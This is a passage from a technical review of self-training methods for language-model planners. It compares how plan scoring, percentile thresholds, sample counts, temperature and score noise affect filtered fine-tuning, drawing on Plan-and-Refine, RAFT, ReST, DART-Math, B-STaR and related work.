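| Full system | 0.6318 | 0.6237 | 0.6010 |

The last column averages the scores for individual questions, so it is lower than the harmonic mean of the two averages beside it.

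An untrained planner raised ICAT-A by 0.0300 over no plan. Coverage rose sharply, but factuality fell, perhaps because the answering model wrote about aspects on which the search had found little. Self-training added another 0.0276, or about 5 per cent, by improving coverage further and recovering most of the lost factuality. The filter may have favoured aspects on which the collection contained relevant material, since those lead to supported claims.

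Training the answering model directly on its own best-scoring answers had much less effect. Gemma 2's ICAT-A score rose by only 0.0054, from 0.5256 to 0.5310, and coverage fell slightly. Without retrieval, the same training raised the score by 0.0100, from 0.5143 to 0.5243, and coverage also fell.

A likely reason is that different plans produce a wider range of answers. Without a plan, the system uses the question itself as the search query, so all the sampled answers to a question draw on the same documents. A new plan changes the documents and the structure of the answer, which gives the filter more varied answers to choose from. Salemi and colleagues make the related argument that a model's opening words commit it to a structure and can lead it to omit important aspects.

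The comparison is limited because the two experiments start from different scores and the table gives one result for each. The significance tests compare the planning systems with the baselines, not the trained planner with the untrained one. With 200 questions, chance could explain a good part of the 0.0276 difference.

Still, with one plan and one answer, the trained planner scored higher than two larger systems that used retrieval, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (0.5640) and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (0.5576). Both are now old models, and neither was trained on ICAT.

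Salemi and colleagues ran only one round, so the 0.0276 gain comes from filtering the base model's plans once. They did not test whether a second round would add to the gain or reverse it.

They also tested planning on 179 questions from the TREC Web Track, a search benchmark for which people wrote the aspects. They used the untrained planner because the benchmark had no training questions. ICAT-A rose from 0.5148 to 0.5943. When measured against the human-written aspects and human labels, the score rose from 0.3203 to 0.3507, so the benefit of planning does not depend entirely on model-written aspects. It is unknown whether the same is true of the benefit of self-training.

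### More plans per question

By default, the full system uses 16 generations per question, divided between sampling plans and editing answers. According to Salemi and colleagues, sampling more plans mainly raises coverage, while more editing mainly raises factuality. Their main results support the claim about editing better than the claim about plans. Going from one plan to sixteen raised coverage by only 0.0011, from 0.6543 to 0.6554, while factuality rose by 0.0209.

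Sixteen plans gave better coverage than one plan with sixteen edits, so the statement holds as a comparison between the two methods. The statement is also based on a separate experiment that gradually increased the number of plans, all sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A single plan sampled this way may cover less than the planner's most likely plan, which produced the 0.6543, and that would leave more room for extra plans to help.

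There is no strong reason to expect coverage to rise with the number of plans, because the system picks one answer and discards the rest instead of merging them. The picker was also trained on ICAT, a harmonic mean of factuality and coverage that rewards a gain in the lower score more. At the trained planner's average scores, a small gain in factuality raises ICAT about 1.3 times as much as an equal gain in coverage.

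The full system has the same coverage as the untrained planner, 0.6318. All of its advantage over a single self-trained plan comes from factuality. Planning contributes about 40 per cent of the total gain over retrieval without a plan, self-training 37 per cent, and the extra plans and edits 24 per cent. Self-training is done only once, but the system has to produce the extra plans and edits for every question.

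### Training several agents on one score

Members of the same group later applied outcome scoring to a team of agents. *CIIR@LiveRAG 2025*, by Salemi, Maddipatla and Zamani, describes mRAG, their entry in a question-answering competition. A coordinator passes work to a planner, a searcher, a summariser, a reasoner, a validator and a generator that writes the answer. Because of the competition's constraints, the researchers used a frozen 10-billion-parameter Falcon 3 model as the generator. All the other agents use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and could be trained.

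For each of 3,500 training questions, the researchers sampled eight trajectories (complete sequences of the agents' actions). They kept the one with the best final answer, or up to three if several tied. They then trained every agent except the generator to reproduce its own actions from the kept trajectories.

To train the agents separately, they assumed that each action depends only on the input its agent receives. The probability of a trajectory τ with actions a_1 … a_n then becomes a simple product:

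p(τ | x) = p(a_1 | x) · p(a_2 | x) · … · p(a_n | x)

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each action contributes its own term to the loss, and each agent can be trained without information about how the others are changing.

The reward gives correctness four times the weight of faithfulness. Correctness measures how fully an answer covers the points in a reference answer, and faithfulness measures how well the retrieved documents support it. The researchers averaged five runs of each measure to make the scores less variable, which comes to 280,000 evaluations for 28,000 trajectories. The reference answers came from DataMorgana, a tool that generates questions and answers from documents, so this version of the method also needed data that Plan-and-Refine does not need.

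On questions from the same tool, the untrained agents were about as correct as ordinary RAG, and the trained agents were more correct. In the competition, mRAG came seventh with a correctness of 0.996 on a scale from −1 to 2, while the winner scored 1.231. One weakness of the correctness reward was that asking the model for longer answers, with no training, raised it from 0.528 to 0.584.

Every action in a winning trajectory gets the same credit, which makes the agents' habits hard to interpret. In two examples from Salemi, Maddipatla and Zamani, the trained searcher tries the same query up to five times, moving down the list of results, before it writes a new one. They see this as sensible persistence with an imperfect search engine. It could also be a harmless habit that was common in the winning trajectories by chance, and we can't tell which from the final answer's score.

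### Scoring each step by later gains

In a game, the state of play can be measured at every moment, so each decision can have its own score. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such scores in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* to train agents for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies. Their planner writes commands such as "Build a Barracks", and an executor turns each one into an instruction for the game.

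They score an action a_t, taken at step t, by the gains that follow it:

score(a_t) = Σ_{k=1}^{20} γ^k · Σ_m [V_m(o_{t+k}) − V_m(o_t)], with γ = 0.95

V_m(o_t) is the value of measure m in the game state o_t. The measures include the resource value of all units and buildings, the size of the army and the number of units mining resources. The sum covers the next 20 steps, or 30 seconds of play, and each later step counts for a little less. Only actions that come from won games and score above a fixed threshold enter the training set.

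Scoring this way needs far fewer runs per decision than outcome scoring. One 13-minute game contains about 500 steps, and the scores are read directly from the game record. Plan-and-Refine would need 500 runs to produce as many scores.

The formula favours quick gains. If a command produces a lasting one-unit increase in one measure, that increase adds about 12.2 to the score if it appears at the next step, 0.36 if it appears at the twentieth, and nothing if it appears later. An investment that produces gains only after two minutes therefore looks worthless, and one that temporarily reduces the army looks harmful. Using only won games partly corrects this, since a player who never invests should win less often. The windows also overlap, so a command can get credit for growth that an earlier one started.

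Fine-tuning raised the win rate of a system based on Qwen2.5-7B from 55.0 to 71.7 per cent (each ±10 points) against the game's built-in opponent at level 6. The share of valid decisions also rose, from 47.8 to 85.5 per cent. Shen and colleagues trained the planner, the executor and the model that checks the planner's commands on a single merged dataset. Much of the improvement may therefore come from fewer faulty instructions, and these figures do not measure how much the plans improved.

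### Judging the process without the answer

A judge could also assess the plan directly. This avoids having to produce and score an answer, and a good plan doesn't get a low score because the executor carried it out badly. But the judge has to predict things that an outcome score already reflects, such as whether a query will find anything and whether the answering model will use what it finds.

An early example is *ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues at Google, 2023), which trained an agent to answer questions through a series of searches. It used a language model's judgements of the agent's steps instead of human labels. After two rounds, a small fine-tuned model did about as well as the original prompted model, which had roughly a hundred times as many parameters. Part of this result comes from imitation, because the small model learned from trajectories that the large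 one had produced. The same model also wrote the searches and the final answer, so the experiment did not test training a planner alone.

#### Checking whether the search was complete

Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, trained a planner that decides when to use a search tool and a code tool before another model writes the answer. Their judge, also a language model, reads the sequence of tool calls and decides whether it gathers everything the question requires. The reward is the average of several yes-or-no verdicts, with deductions for repeated or faulty calls. A trajectory in the wrong format gets −1. Training still requires running the tools, but it doesn't require a finished answer or a reference answer.

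To test the completeness judge, Li and colleagues labelled 925 trajectories and their answers by hand. The judge matched these labels 74.59 per cent of the time, compared with 65.30 per cent for a judge based on the final answer.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Li and colleagues also report each judge's F1, which is high when a judge approves most of the good samples and few bad ones. It was 84.64 per cent for the completeness judge and 76.17 per cent for the answer judge. If F1 treats "good" as the positive label, at least 70 per cent of the samples must have been good, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with the labels at least that often. The same arithmetic implies that the completeness judge correctly rejected only about 42 samples, while the answer judge correctly rejected about 91. The completeness judge was better mainly because it approved more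 good samples, but a filter that keeps only the top few per cent also has to reject bad ones.

The planner improved the final answers. Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-8B, then tested both on 855 Chinese factual questions that require tools. The planner-only version, trained with the completeness reward, led to correct answers 51.6 per cent of the time. The other version, trained to both plan and answer with a reward for the final answer, reached 45.2 per cent. The two versions differ in what they learned to do as well as in the reward. The planner-only version already led by 3.0 points at an earlier stage, after only fine-tuning on a teacher's examples, so roughly half of the final 6.4-point gap may come from training the planner separately.

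On the company's own questions, the planner scored 82.7 per cent for completeness, against 69.6 for the version trained on answers. This is weaker evidence of quality, because the planner's reward was designed to raise this same measure.

#### A critic that grades the plan

Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, go further and grade the plan before anyone acts on it. Their system gives one language model four roles. The Challenger writes mathematics and programming problems, the Planner outlines a solution, the Solver carries it out, and the Critic grades both problems and plans from 1 to 10. The system converts each grade to a score s_p between 0 and 1. The Planner's reward is

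r_p = 0.5 · s_p + 0.5 · r_f

where r_f measures whether the plan is in the required format. The formula has no term for a correct answer. A plan with a grade of 8 and perfect formatting earns 0.89 whether the Solver succeeds or fails.

Correctness affects the Planner only indirectly. A program checks the Solver's answers, and the result makes up 60 per cent of the Solver's reward. Since all four roles share the same weights, training the Solver also changes the Planner. The Critic's reward depends only on format, so it is not directly trained to give higher grades to plans that work. Because of the shared weights, the Critic and the Planner could also come to favour the same kind of plan, whether or not it is useful.

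SAGE raised average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 47.6 to 50.1 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent for the stronger Qwen3-4B. Peng and colleagues also tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, with training switched off for individual roles. Average accuracy fell from 42.0 to 38.2 per cent without Solver training, to 39.5 without Challenger training and to 40.4 without Critic training. They did not report the same test for the Planner, so it is unknown how much the plan grades contributed.

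Validation accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter model peaked at 69.5 per cent after 100 to 140 training steps and fell to 61.6 per cent by step 240. Peng and colleagues suspect the model had become too specialised in problems it had created itself. Unreliable plan grades might also have contributed.

SAGE also uses the Critic to filter plans. If a plan scores below 0.3, equivalent to a grade of 3.7, the Solver works without it. Developers could use a similar check to reduce the computation needed for outcome scoring. If a critic discarded half of Plan-and-Refine's plans before execution, the number of runs would fall from 70,000 to 35,000. The critic would only need to identify hopeless plans, which is easier than finding the best one, but any good plan it rejected by mistake would never be executed.

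## Setting the threshold by percentile

Once every plan has a score, the filter needs a cut-off. The cut-off affects how many plans are kept, how good they are, and which questions they come from.

### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest filter keeps every plan that scores above a fixed number, such as 0.7. ReST's rising thresholds work this way, and so does a check that keeps only correct answers. With a pooled percentile, the filter ranks the plans for all questions together and keeps, say, the top 20 per cent. With a per-input percentile, the filter ranks the plans for each question separately, so every question supplies the same number of plans unless some scores tie.

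Gulcehre and colleagues also tested a cut-off between the average and the highest score for each input:

τ_γ(x) = γ · V_max(x) + (1 − γ) · V_mean(x)

V_mean(x) and V_max(x) are the average and highest scores for input x, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, every output above the average passes, and as γ approaches 1, only the highest-scoring one does.

Suppose a planner writes ten plans for an easy question and ten for a hard one, with these scores:

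- Easy: 0.74, 0.75, 0.77, 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.84, 0.85, 0.87 (average 0.80)
- Hard: 0.20, 0.23, 0.25, 0.27, 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.31, 0.35, 0.52 (average 0.30)

The last column below assumes that the planner learns to write plans exactly as good as the kept ones, and that its plans get no better or worse on questions with no kept plans.

| Filter | Easy plans kept | Hard plans kept | Average score of kept plans | Planner's average after training |
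|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No filter | 10 | 10 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Fixed score of 0.7 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Pooled, top 20 per cent | 4 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Per input, top 20 per cent | 2 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Halfway between mean and maximum | 3 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

The pooled threshold produces the training set with the highest average score, 0.84, but the planner hardly improves. Most of the gain in average score comes from leaving out the hard question, and the planner will still get hard questions in use. The fixed score threshold does even worse because it accepts every plan for an easy question, whether good or mediocre.

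The halfway point does best here because one plan for a hard question scored 0.52, while the next best scored 0.35. The high score raised the cut-off to 0.41, which left that plan as the only example for its question. If it scored well only by luck, the planner learns nothing useful from it. A percentile cut-off would also have kept the second-best plan.

### How a single cut-off favours easy questions

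*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found this bias in MetaMathQA, a public mathematics training set. Its creators had sampled the same number of solutions to each problem in the MATH dataset and discarded the wrong ones, which amounts to a fixed threshold. For 51.1 per cent of the problems at the highest difficulty level, no new solution survived. That level has more problems than any other in MATH, but it supplied only 10.5 per cent of the surviving solutions.

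To correct the imbalance, Tong and colleagues still required a correct answer but sampled more attempts at the hard problems. In one version, they sampled until each problem had 40 correct solutions. In another, the target rose with the problem's failure rate, up to 192. They compared these datasets with an ordinary one of the same size, about 590,000 examples. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 39.7 per cent on MATH after training on the ordinary data, 45.3 per cent with equal numbers of solutions per problem, and 46.6 per cent with more solutions for harder problems. For two models already stronger at mathematics, the average gain over six benchmarks was only about one point.

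A separate model, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, wrote all the solutions, so this was not self-training. The result is still good evidence that the mix of questions matters when the number of examples is fixed.

Applying the percentile to each input separately also evens out the mix of easy and hard questions, but it accepts lower scores on the hard ones. Every hard example in the DART-Math data has a correct final answer, whereas the two hard plans in the table above scored only 0.35 and 0.52. The benefit Tong and colleagues measured may therefore not fully carry over.

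#### Scores that don't compare across questions

A pooled threshold also assumes that a score means the same thing for every question. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, explain why this can fail for a reward model trained on human preferences. RAFT stands for Reward rAnked FineTuning, a method for training chat and image models on their best-scoring outputs. Its reward model learned from pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the formula

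P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)))

The predicted preference between two responses to a prompt depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to that prompt would leave the predictions unchanged, so the training data can't determine whether the prompt's rewards should be high or low overall. A threshold pooled across prompts would then favor prompts whose rewards happen to be high. Dong and colleagues therefore rank the responses to each prompt separately, though they note that pooling needs fewer samples when scores are comparable across prompts.

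ICAT scores are easier to compare because both parts of the score are shares of a total. But if the document collection has little on a subject, the answer will score badly whatever the plan. A pooled threshold would mostly remove such questions, even when the planner had found the best searches available.

### Experiments with different percentiles

Gulcehre and colleagues set the threshold for each German sentence at a percentile of its translations' rewards. The average reward rose with the percentile, but the gains became smaller after the 90th, which keeps about 10 of a sentence's 100 translations. Cut-offs between the mean and the maximum gave similar results, and so did fixed thresholds. The number of Improve steps and the schedule for raising the threshold had a large effect on the final reward.

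The type of threshold mattered less for translation than the bias in the mathematics data would suggest, and one likely reason is the amount of data. With about 160,000 source sentences, a fixed threshold could remove all the translations of many difficult ones and still leave plenty of variety. Single sentences probably also differ less in difficulty than competition problems do. Losing the hard questions would be more serious for Plan-and-Refine, which has far fewer to begin with.

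RAFT keeps only the best of K responses to each prompt, which is the strictest possible percentile. Gulcehre and colleagues describe this as a fixed quantile, so the same share of samples passes every time. Dong and colleagues used RAFT to train LLaMA-7B on conversations about being helpful and harmless, repeating the process with new samples until the reward stopped rising.

| Responses per prompt (K) | Share kept | Average reward on test prompts |
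|---|---:|---:|
| Before RAFT | | 0.772 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 2.180 |
| 16 | 6.25% | 2.251 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 2.329 |

Raising the number of samples, K, from 8 to 32 made the improvement over the starting model only about 11 per cent larger. In a comparison on 100 prompts, at a slightly higher temperature, human judges preferred the K = 32 model 40 times and the K = 8 model 24 times, with 36 ties.

#### The Plan-and-Refine sweep

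Salemi and colleagues trained their planner at several percentiles and tested each version on ANTIQUE with a single plan per question. Results improved as the percentile rose, peaked at the 95th, and fell when only the highest-scoring plan entered the training set. The values appear only in a graph. With only 200 test questions, small differences between neighbouring percentiles could easily be due to chance.

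A threshold at the 95th percentile keeps two of the 32 plans for each question. The maximum keeps one, as does any percentile above about the 97th. The fall at the end of the sweep therefore occurs as the number of examples per question drops from two to one.

Salemi and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of other high-quality plans. Repetition in training could also contribute. Training could pass over each pair up to 29 times at the 95th percentile, and up to 59 times with one plan per question. Choosing the model version that does best on the validation questions limits the damage from overfitting but can't replace the missing examples.

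RAFT's results support this explanation. RAFT also kept one response out of 32 and worked well, but it trained for 10 to 12 stages with 2,048 prompts in each, so the model saw more than 20,000 selected responses, each only twice. The strict filter may do harm mainly when there are few questions. Sampling 64 plans per question and keeping two would test this directly, because it is as selective as keeping one of 32 but leaves twice as many examples.

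### Ties and coarse scores

A percentile works best when few plans have the same score. If a judge grades 32 plans from 1 to 5 and gives 12 of them a 5, the 95th percentile is 5. Plan-and-Refine keeps plans that score at or above the threshold, so it would keep all 12. ReST keeps only plans that score above the threshold, so it would keep none.

Scores of 0 and 1 cause worse problems. The table shows how many of 32 plans each rule would keep at the 95th percentile.

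| Successful plans out of 32 | 95th percentile | Kept if score ≥ threshold | Kept if score > threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

When scores are pass-or-fail, the "equal or above" rule adds 31 failures to the training set for a question with a single success, and the "strictly above" rule adds nothing for a question with ten successes. It is better to keep the successes and cap their number, as ReST-EM does at 10 solutions per problem.

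ICAT is finer than a pass-or-fail score but still takes discrete values. If the scorer lists ten aspects, coverage can take only 11 values. Factuality depends on the number of claims, which varies between answers, so exact ties should be less common in the combined score. A developer can break ties at random or by preferring the plans that differ most from those already selected. Either method limits the number of examples per question.

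### How far one filter moves the planner

A stricter filter asks the planner to change more. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which appeared in the derivation of ReST-EM, can measure the change. For two distributions P and Q over plans, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_p P(p) · log(P(p) / Q(p))

The sum is the average logarithm of the ratio of each plan's probability under P to its probability under Q, weighted by P's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

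Let π(p | x) be the probability that the planner writes plan p for question x, and let q be the kept fraction. As in the E-step of ReST-EM, the plans that pass keep their original proportions. Their probabilities must again add up to 1, which means dividing each by q:

π_kept(p | x) = π(p | x) / q if the plan passes, and 0 otherwise

For every plan that passes, the ratio of the new probability to the old one is 1/q. The average of its logarithm is therefore

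KL(π_kept ‖ π) = log(1/q)

| Kept fraction | Change in a surviving plan's probability | KL divergence |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 2 times | 0.7 nats |
| 20% | 5 times | 1.6 nats |
| 10% | 10 times | 2.3 nats |
| 5% | 20 times | 3.0 nats |
| 1% | 100 times | 4.6 nats |

Halving the kept fraction always adds about 0.7 nats to KL(π_kept ‖ π), no matter how much better the surviving plans are than the rest. The reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π_kept), would be infinite because the filter gives some of the planner's plans a probability of zero.

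Computing the percentile threshold separately for each question applies the same selection pressure to every question. In the earlier example with ten plans per question, this keeps two plans for each question, a pressure of 1.6 nats. The pooled threshold keeps four plans for the easy question, a pressure of 0.9 nats, and none for the hard question, which leaves the model no plans to train on for that question.

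#### Why the real figure is smaller

The formula assumes that a plan always passes or always fails, but in practice the result can change between runs because the plan's score varies or because it is compared with different plans. If a(p) is the chance that plan p passes, its new probability is π(p | x) · a(p) / q. Since a(p) can't exceed 1, the divergence can't exceed log(1/q). If every plan had the same chance of passing, the filter would select at random and the divergence would be zero.

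Competition within a small sample makes a noticeable difference. A plan that is better than a fraction u of the planner's possible plans will be the best of n with a chance proportional to u^(n−1). Working through the average gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For the best of 32, this is 2.5 nats, compared with log 32 = 3.5. For the best two of 32, it is about 2.1 nats, compared with log 16 = 2.8. Both figures assume consistent scores without ties, so the target in Plan-and-Refine was probably somewhat closer to the original planner than these numbers suggest.

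The trained planner may fall short of the target or overshoot it. Stopping early leaves it closer to the base model, while many passes over a few thousand pairs can make it concentrate on those particular plans. Additional rounds of filtering can move it further from the base model.

#### A penalty for moving too far

Dong and colleagues also tried to limit the movement directly. They ranked responses by a modified reward,

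r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(p_current(y | x) / p_initial(y | x))

which subtracts more from responses that the current model has become much more likely to write than the initial one. With K = 8, raising β from 0 to 0.1 kept the model closer to its starting point and reduced the test reward from 2.143 to 2.029. The penalty needs an extra calculation with both models for every response.

The penalty would have no effect in a single-round system such as Plan-and-Refine. All the plans come from the base model, so the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is zero. In the first round, the kept fraction and the amount of training have to serve the penalty's purpose instead.

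### When every plan is bad

The main weakness of setting a percentile threshold separately for each input is that it always keeps some plans, even when they all score poorly. If a question's 32 answers all score between 0.05 and 0.14, the two best plans still enter the training set and count as much as plans that scored 0.9 on other questions.

When all 32 plans fail, a percentile threshold still keeps the best two. Training on them may help a little if the scores are accurate, because they are at least better than the other 30. But the differences between failed plans are often small, so chance has more influence on the ranking. The planner also learns every feature that the two kept plans share with the other 30.

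#### Adding a minimum score

The simplest remedy is to require a minimum score m as well as a high rank:

threshold for question x = max(α_x, m)

In the earlier example, a minimum of 0.4 would remove the hard question's plan that scored 0.35 and keep the one that scored 0.52. A minimum of 0.6 would remove the hard question entirely, which the percentile was supposed to prevent. The minimum should therefore be low enough to remove only failures.

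Plan-and-Refine has no minimum score, and no value of m suits every scoring function. A developer could sort the questions by their best score, read some answers at different points on the list, and set m where the answers become useless. This takes little time and also shows whether low scores come from bad plans, gaps in the document collection or mistakes by the scorer.

#### Sampling more, or dropping the question

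If no plan passes the minimum, the developer can sample more plans for that question. With a limit of 2,048 attempts per problem, Tong and colleagues reached 40 correct solutions for over 90 per cent of their problems, using about 5 million samples in total. Their final datasets took around 150 million samples and 160 days of computing on one data-centre graphics card. For a planner, 2,048 executor runs on one question would be as many as 64 ordinary questions need with 32 plans each.

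The alternative is to drop the question, which may do less harm than it seems. When Tong and colleagues made sure that every problem had at least one generated solution in an otherwise ordinary dataset, accuracy on the difficult MATH test barely improved. One example was apparently too little for the model to learn a hard type of problem. For easy problems, one was often enough. In a small dataset weighted towards hard problems, guaranteeing one solution to each easy problem raised accuracy on school mathematics by about 8 points.

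Developers should still look at which questions they are dropping. If these all concern one subject, the planner will get no practice on it.

#### Repairing failed attempts

*Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tries to correct failed attempts so they can be used to train language agents, which work through a task in a series of thoughts and actions. The agent tries each training task three times, and successful attempts go into the training set. A second model, the reflector, rewrites each failed attempt once, using feedback such as an error message or software test results. If the new version succeeds, it also joins the training set.

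The reflector learns from pairs of failed and successful attempts at the same task. The finished agent runs without the reflector, so the repairs add no computation after training.

| Task | Training tasks solved without repair | Training tasks solved with repair | Test score before training | After self-training | After self-training with repair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 37.1% | 50.8% | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
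| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) | 11.2% | 48.0% | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 66.9% | 77.3% | 48.6% | 54.5% | 56.4% |

Repair helped most in ALFWorld, where the agent had solved very few training tasks on its own. In the other two tasks, it had already succeeded a fair number of times, and the extra examples added about 2 points.

Sampling more attempts did not work as well as adding repair. Dou and colleagues increased the number of attempts per task from one to six, roughly matching three attempts plus three repairs. The agent solved fewer training tasks than it did with repair, and its test performance levelled off lower. An untrained reflector also did worse on HotpotQA, with a usable attempt for 43.7 per cent of the training tasks and a test score of 28.8 per cent.

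These gains depend on reliable feedback during training. The HotpotQA experiment checks answers against a known correct answer, which Plan-and-Refine doesn't have. ICAT could supply a list of unsupported claims and missed aspects instead, and a reflector could use it to rewrite the plan. Each repair would require another executor run. The list would also reveal aspects the scorer checks for, so the new plan might simply copy them.

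A successful repair can add a training example that the planner would almost never have generated, which filtering alone can't do. As a result, log(1/q) no longer limits how far the training data can move from the base model.

### Choosing the number of samples and the percentile together

How many plans a percentile threshold keeps depends on how many are sampled. With eight plans per question, a 95th-percentile threshold keeps only the best one, while with 100 it keeps five. It is more useful to decide how many plans to keep per question and how strict the selection should be, then work out how many samples this requires.

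The table gives some options for the 2,183 questions that Plan-and-Refine has left for training. The last column shows how many standard deviations above its question's mean the average kept plan would score, assuming each question's scores follow a bell curve. A standard deviation is a typical distance from the mean.

| Plans sampled per question | Plans kept | Executor runs | Training pairs | Average advantage of kept plans |
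|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 1 | 17,500 | 2,183 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 1 | 35,000 | 2,183 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 1 | 70,000 | 2,183 | 2.1 |
| 32 | 2 | 70,000 | 4,366 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 4 | 70,000 | 8,732 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 4 | 140,000 | 8,732 | 1.9 |

Keeping one plan per question instead of two raises the average advantage by only about 0.2 standard deviations and halves the training set. If a question's ICAT scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, the gain is 0.01 per example. With so few questions, keeping two to four plans per question seems a sensible starting point. A developer with 50,000 questions could keep only the best plan for each and still have plenty of examples. That developer might also do better to sample eight plans each for many questions than 32 each for a few.

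Drawing more samples always improves the selection, but with diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues show that when rewards are bounded, the advantage of choosing the best of K samples grows no faster than the square root of log K. Going from 8 to 32 samples therefore raises this upper bound by 29 per cent but requires four times as much sampling. In their experiments, total training time rose only from 5 to about 7 hours, partly because training with more samples finished in fewer stages. The time saving would be smaller for a planner with a slow executor.

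#### Temperature

A higher sampling temperature gives more varied plans, but more of them are poor. For the starting model in RAFT, the average reward of the best of eight responses fell from 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 to 2.48 at 1.0. Taking the best of 32 instead raised it to 3.43 at the higher temperature. After training, the model that used the best of 32 at 1.0 had a higher reward than the one that used the best of eight at 0.7, and its responses used a wider range of words.

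Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STaR*, choose the temperature and threshold automatically in each round. Their method scores each setting on a small set of training problems, 600 in the mathematics experiments. For problem i, the balance score is

bs_i = min(n′_i / n\*, 1) · (n′_i / n_i)

where n_i is the number of solutions that pass the filter, n′_i is the number of different correct solutions among them, and n\* is the number wanted per problem. The first factor rewards having enough correct solutions, up to the target, and the second rewards having few wrong ones.

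Suppose the model writes 64 solutions, 16 of them correct and all different, and the target is eight correct solutions. A strict filter that keeps only two solutions, both correct, has a balance score of 2/8 × 1 = 0.25. Keeping all 64 scores 1 × 16/64 = 0.25. A moderate filter that keeps 12 solutions, nine of them correct, scores 1 × 9/12 = 0.75.

On mathematics problems, B-STaR raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1.1 over nine rounds and lowered the reward threshold slightly, from 0 to −0.1, after the first round. ReST raises its threshold instead, but it does so on one fixed batch of samples, while B-STaR draws new samples each round, so the two schedules don't directly contradict each other. B-STaR's single small threshold change is also weak evidence for starting strict and relaxing later.

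Zeng and colleagues tested the two adjustments separately with Mistral-7B:

| What the method adjusts | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Threshold only | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Temperature only | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| Both | 53.8% | 27.8% |

Temperature mattered more on GSM8K, and on MATH making both adjustments worked clearly better than making either one alone. A planner with graded scores could use the same formula by counting plans above the minimum score as correct.

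#### Testing the choice cheaply

The developer can try another percentile by filtering the same scored plans again, whereas trying another temperature requires new plans and new executor runs. With 32 scored plans per question, the developer can train separate planners on the best one, two and four plans and compare them on the validation questions. All three should have the same number of training steps, and recording how often each run repeats its examples is useful. If the planner trained on only the best plan per question does best early and then gets worse, the problem is probably repetition, and a shorter run or more questions may help more than a looser percentile.

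## Telling good plans from lucky runs

A percentile threshold selects plans by their recorded scores, but the same plan can score differently each time the executor runs it. The answering model samples its words, so it may write a different answer from the same plan and documents. A live search engine may return different pages. If a language model does the scoring, it may grade the same answer differently the second time.

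A plan's true worth is its average score over many runs. Han and colleagues define it in this way for reasoning plans, as the chance that the frozen executor succeeds, given the randomness in its sampling. The recorded scores for one question therefore vary for two reasons:

variance of recorded scores = variance of true worth between plans + average variance between runs of one plan

The second term is noise. *Personalization as Inverse Planning* (2026), a paper on generating slides, uses this decomposition to show that the executor's randomness enters the planner's training signal. Replacing each score with the plan's average score removes this noise. Salemi and colleagues run each of their 32 plans only once, so which plans pass their filter depends on luck as well as quality.

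### A filter that prefers gambles

A hypothetical planner writes two types of plan equally often. Type A always scores 0.70. Type B scores 1.0 in 30 per cent of runs and 0.4 in the rest, for an average of 0.58. Type A is better, and the planner averages 0.64 overall.

A developer samples 16 plans of each type, runs each one once and keeps the top two. If at least two of the B plans score 1.0, they take both places. The chance that fewer than two do so is

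0.7¹⁶ + 16 · 0.3 · 0.7¹⁵ ≈ 0.026

Both kept plans are therefore type B about 97 per cent of the time. A planner that learns to write such plans will average close to 0.58, worse than before training, even though its training plans have recorded scores of 1.0.

Sampling more plans makes this outcome even more likely, but a looser threshold helps. Keeping every plan that scores above 0.64 would retain all 16 A plans and about five B plans, and the planner's average would rise to about 0.67.

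ReST's improvement argument assumes that each output has a fixed score, which isn't true in this example. A B plan passes the filter with a recorded score of 1.0, but its true worth is below the old average.

Gulcehre and colleagues warn that a threshold filter can favour high-variance outcomes when the environment is random. They set this problem aside for translation, which they treat as deterministic because adding a given word to a sentence always produces the same longer sentence.

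#### The theory behind the warning

Their warning cites *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022), which studies agents that learn from records of past behaviour. One method it analyses sorts the records by total reward and imitates the top few per cent, which is the same filter applied to sequences of actions. As with plans, the filter makes the new agent more likely to take actions that often reach the cut-off, however badly those actions do in other runs. The B plans above reach a cut-off of 1.0 in 30 per cent of runs, while the A plans never reach it.

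In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses equally often between a sure reward of 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 1. Training it only on runs that score 1 teaches it to always take the gamble, which lowers its average reward from 0.5 to 0.1.

In the second case, every reward is 0 or 1. The good action succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the bad action 10 per cent, but the agent chooses the good action only 10 per cent of the time. After filtering, it chooses each action half the time, which raises its average reward from 0.18 to 0.5. The best possible average is 0.9.

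Pass-or-fail scores are generally safer than graded ones. Keeping only the successes can't lower the average score, so noise only slows the improvement. With graded scores and a high cut-off, noise can lower the average.

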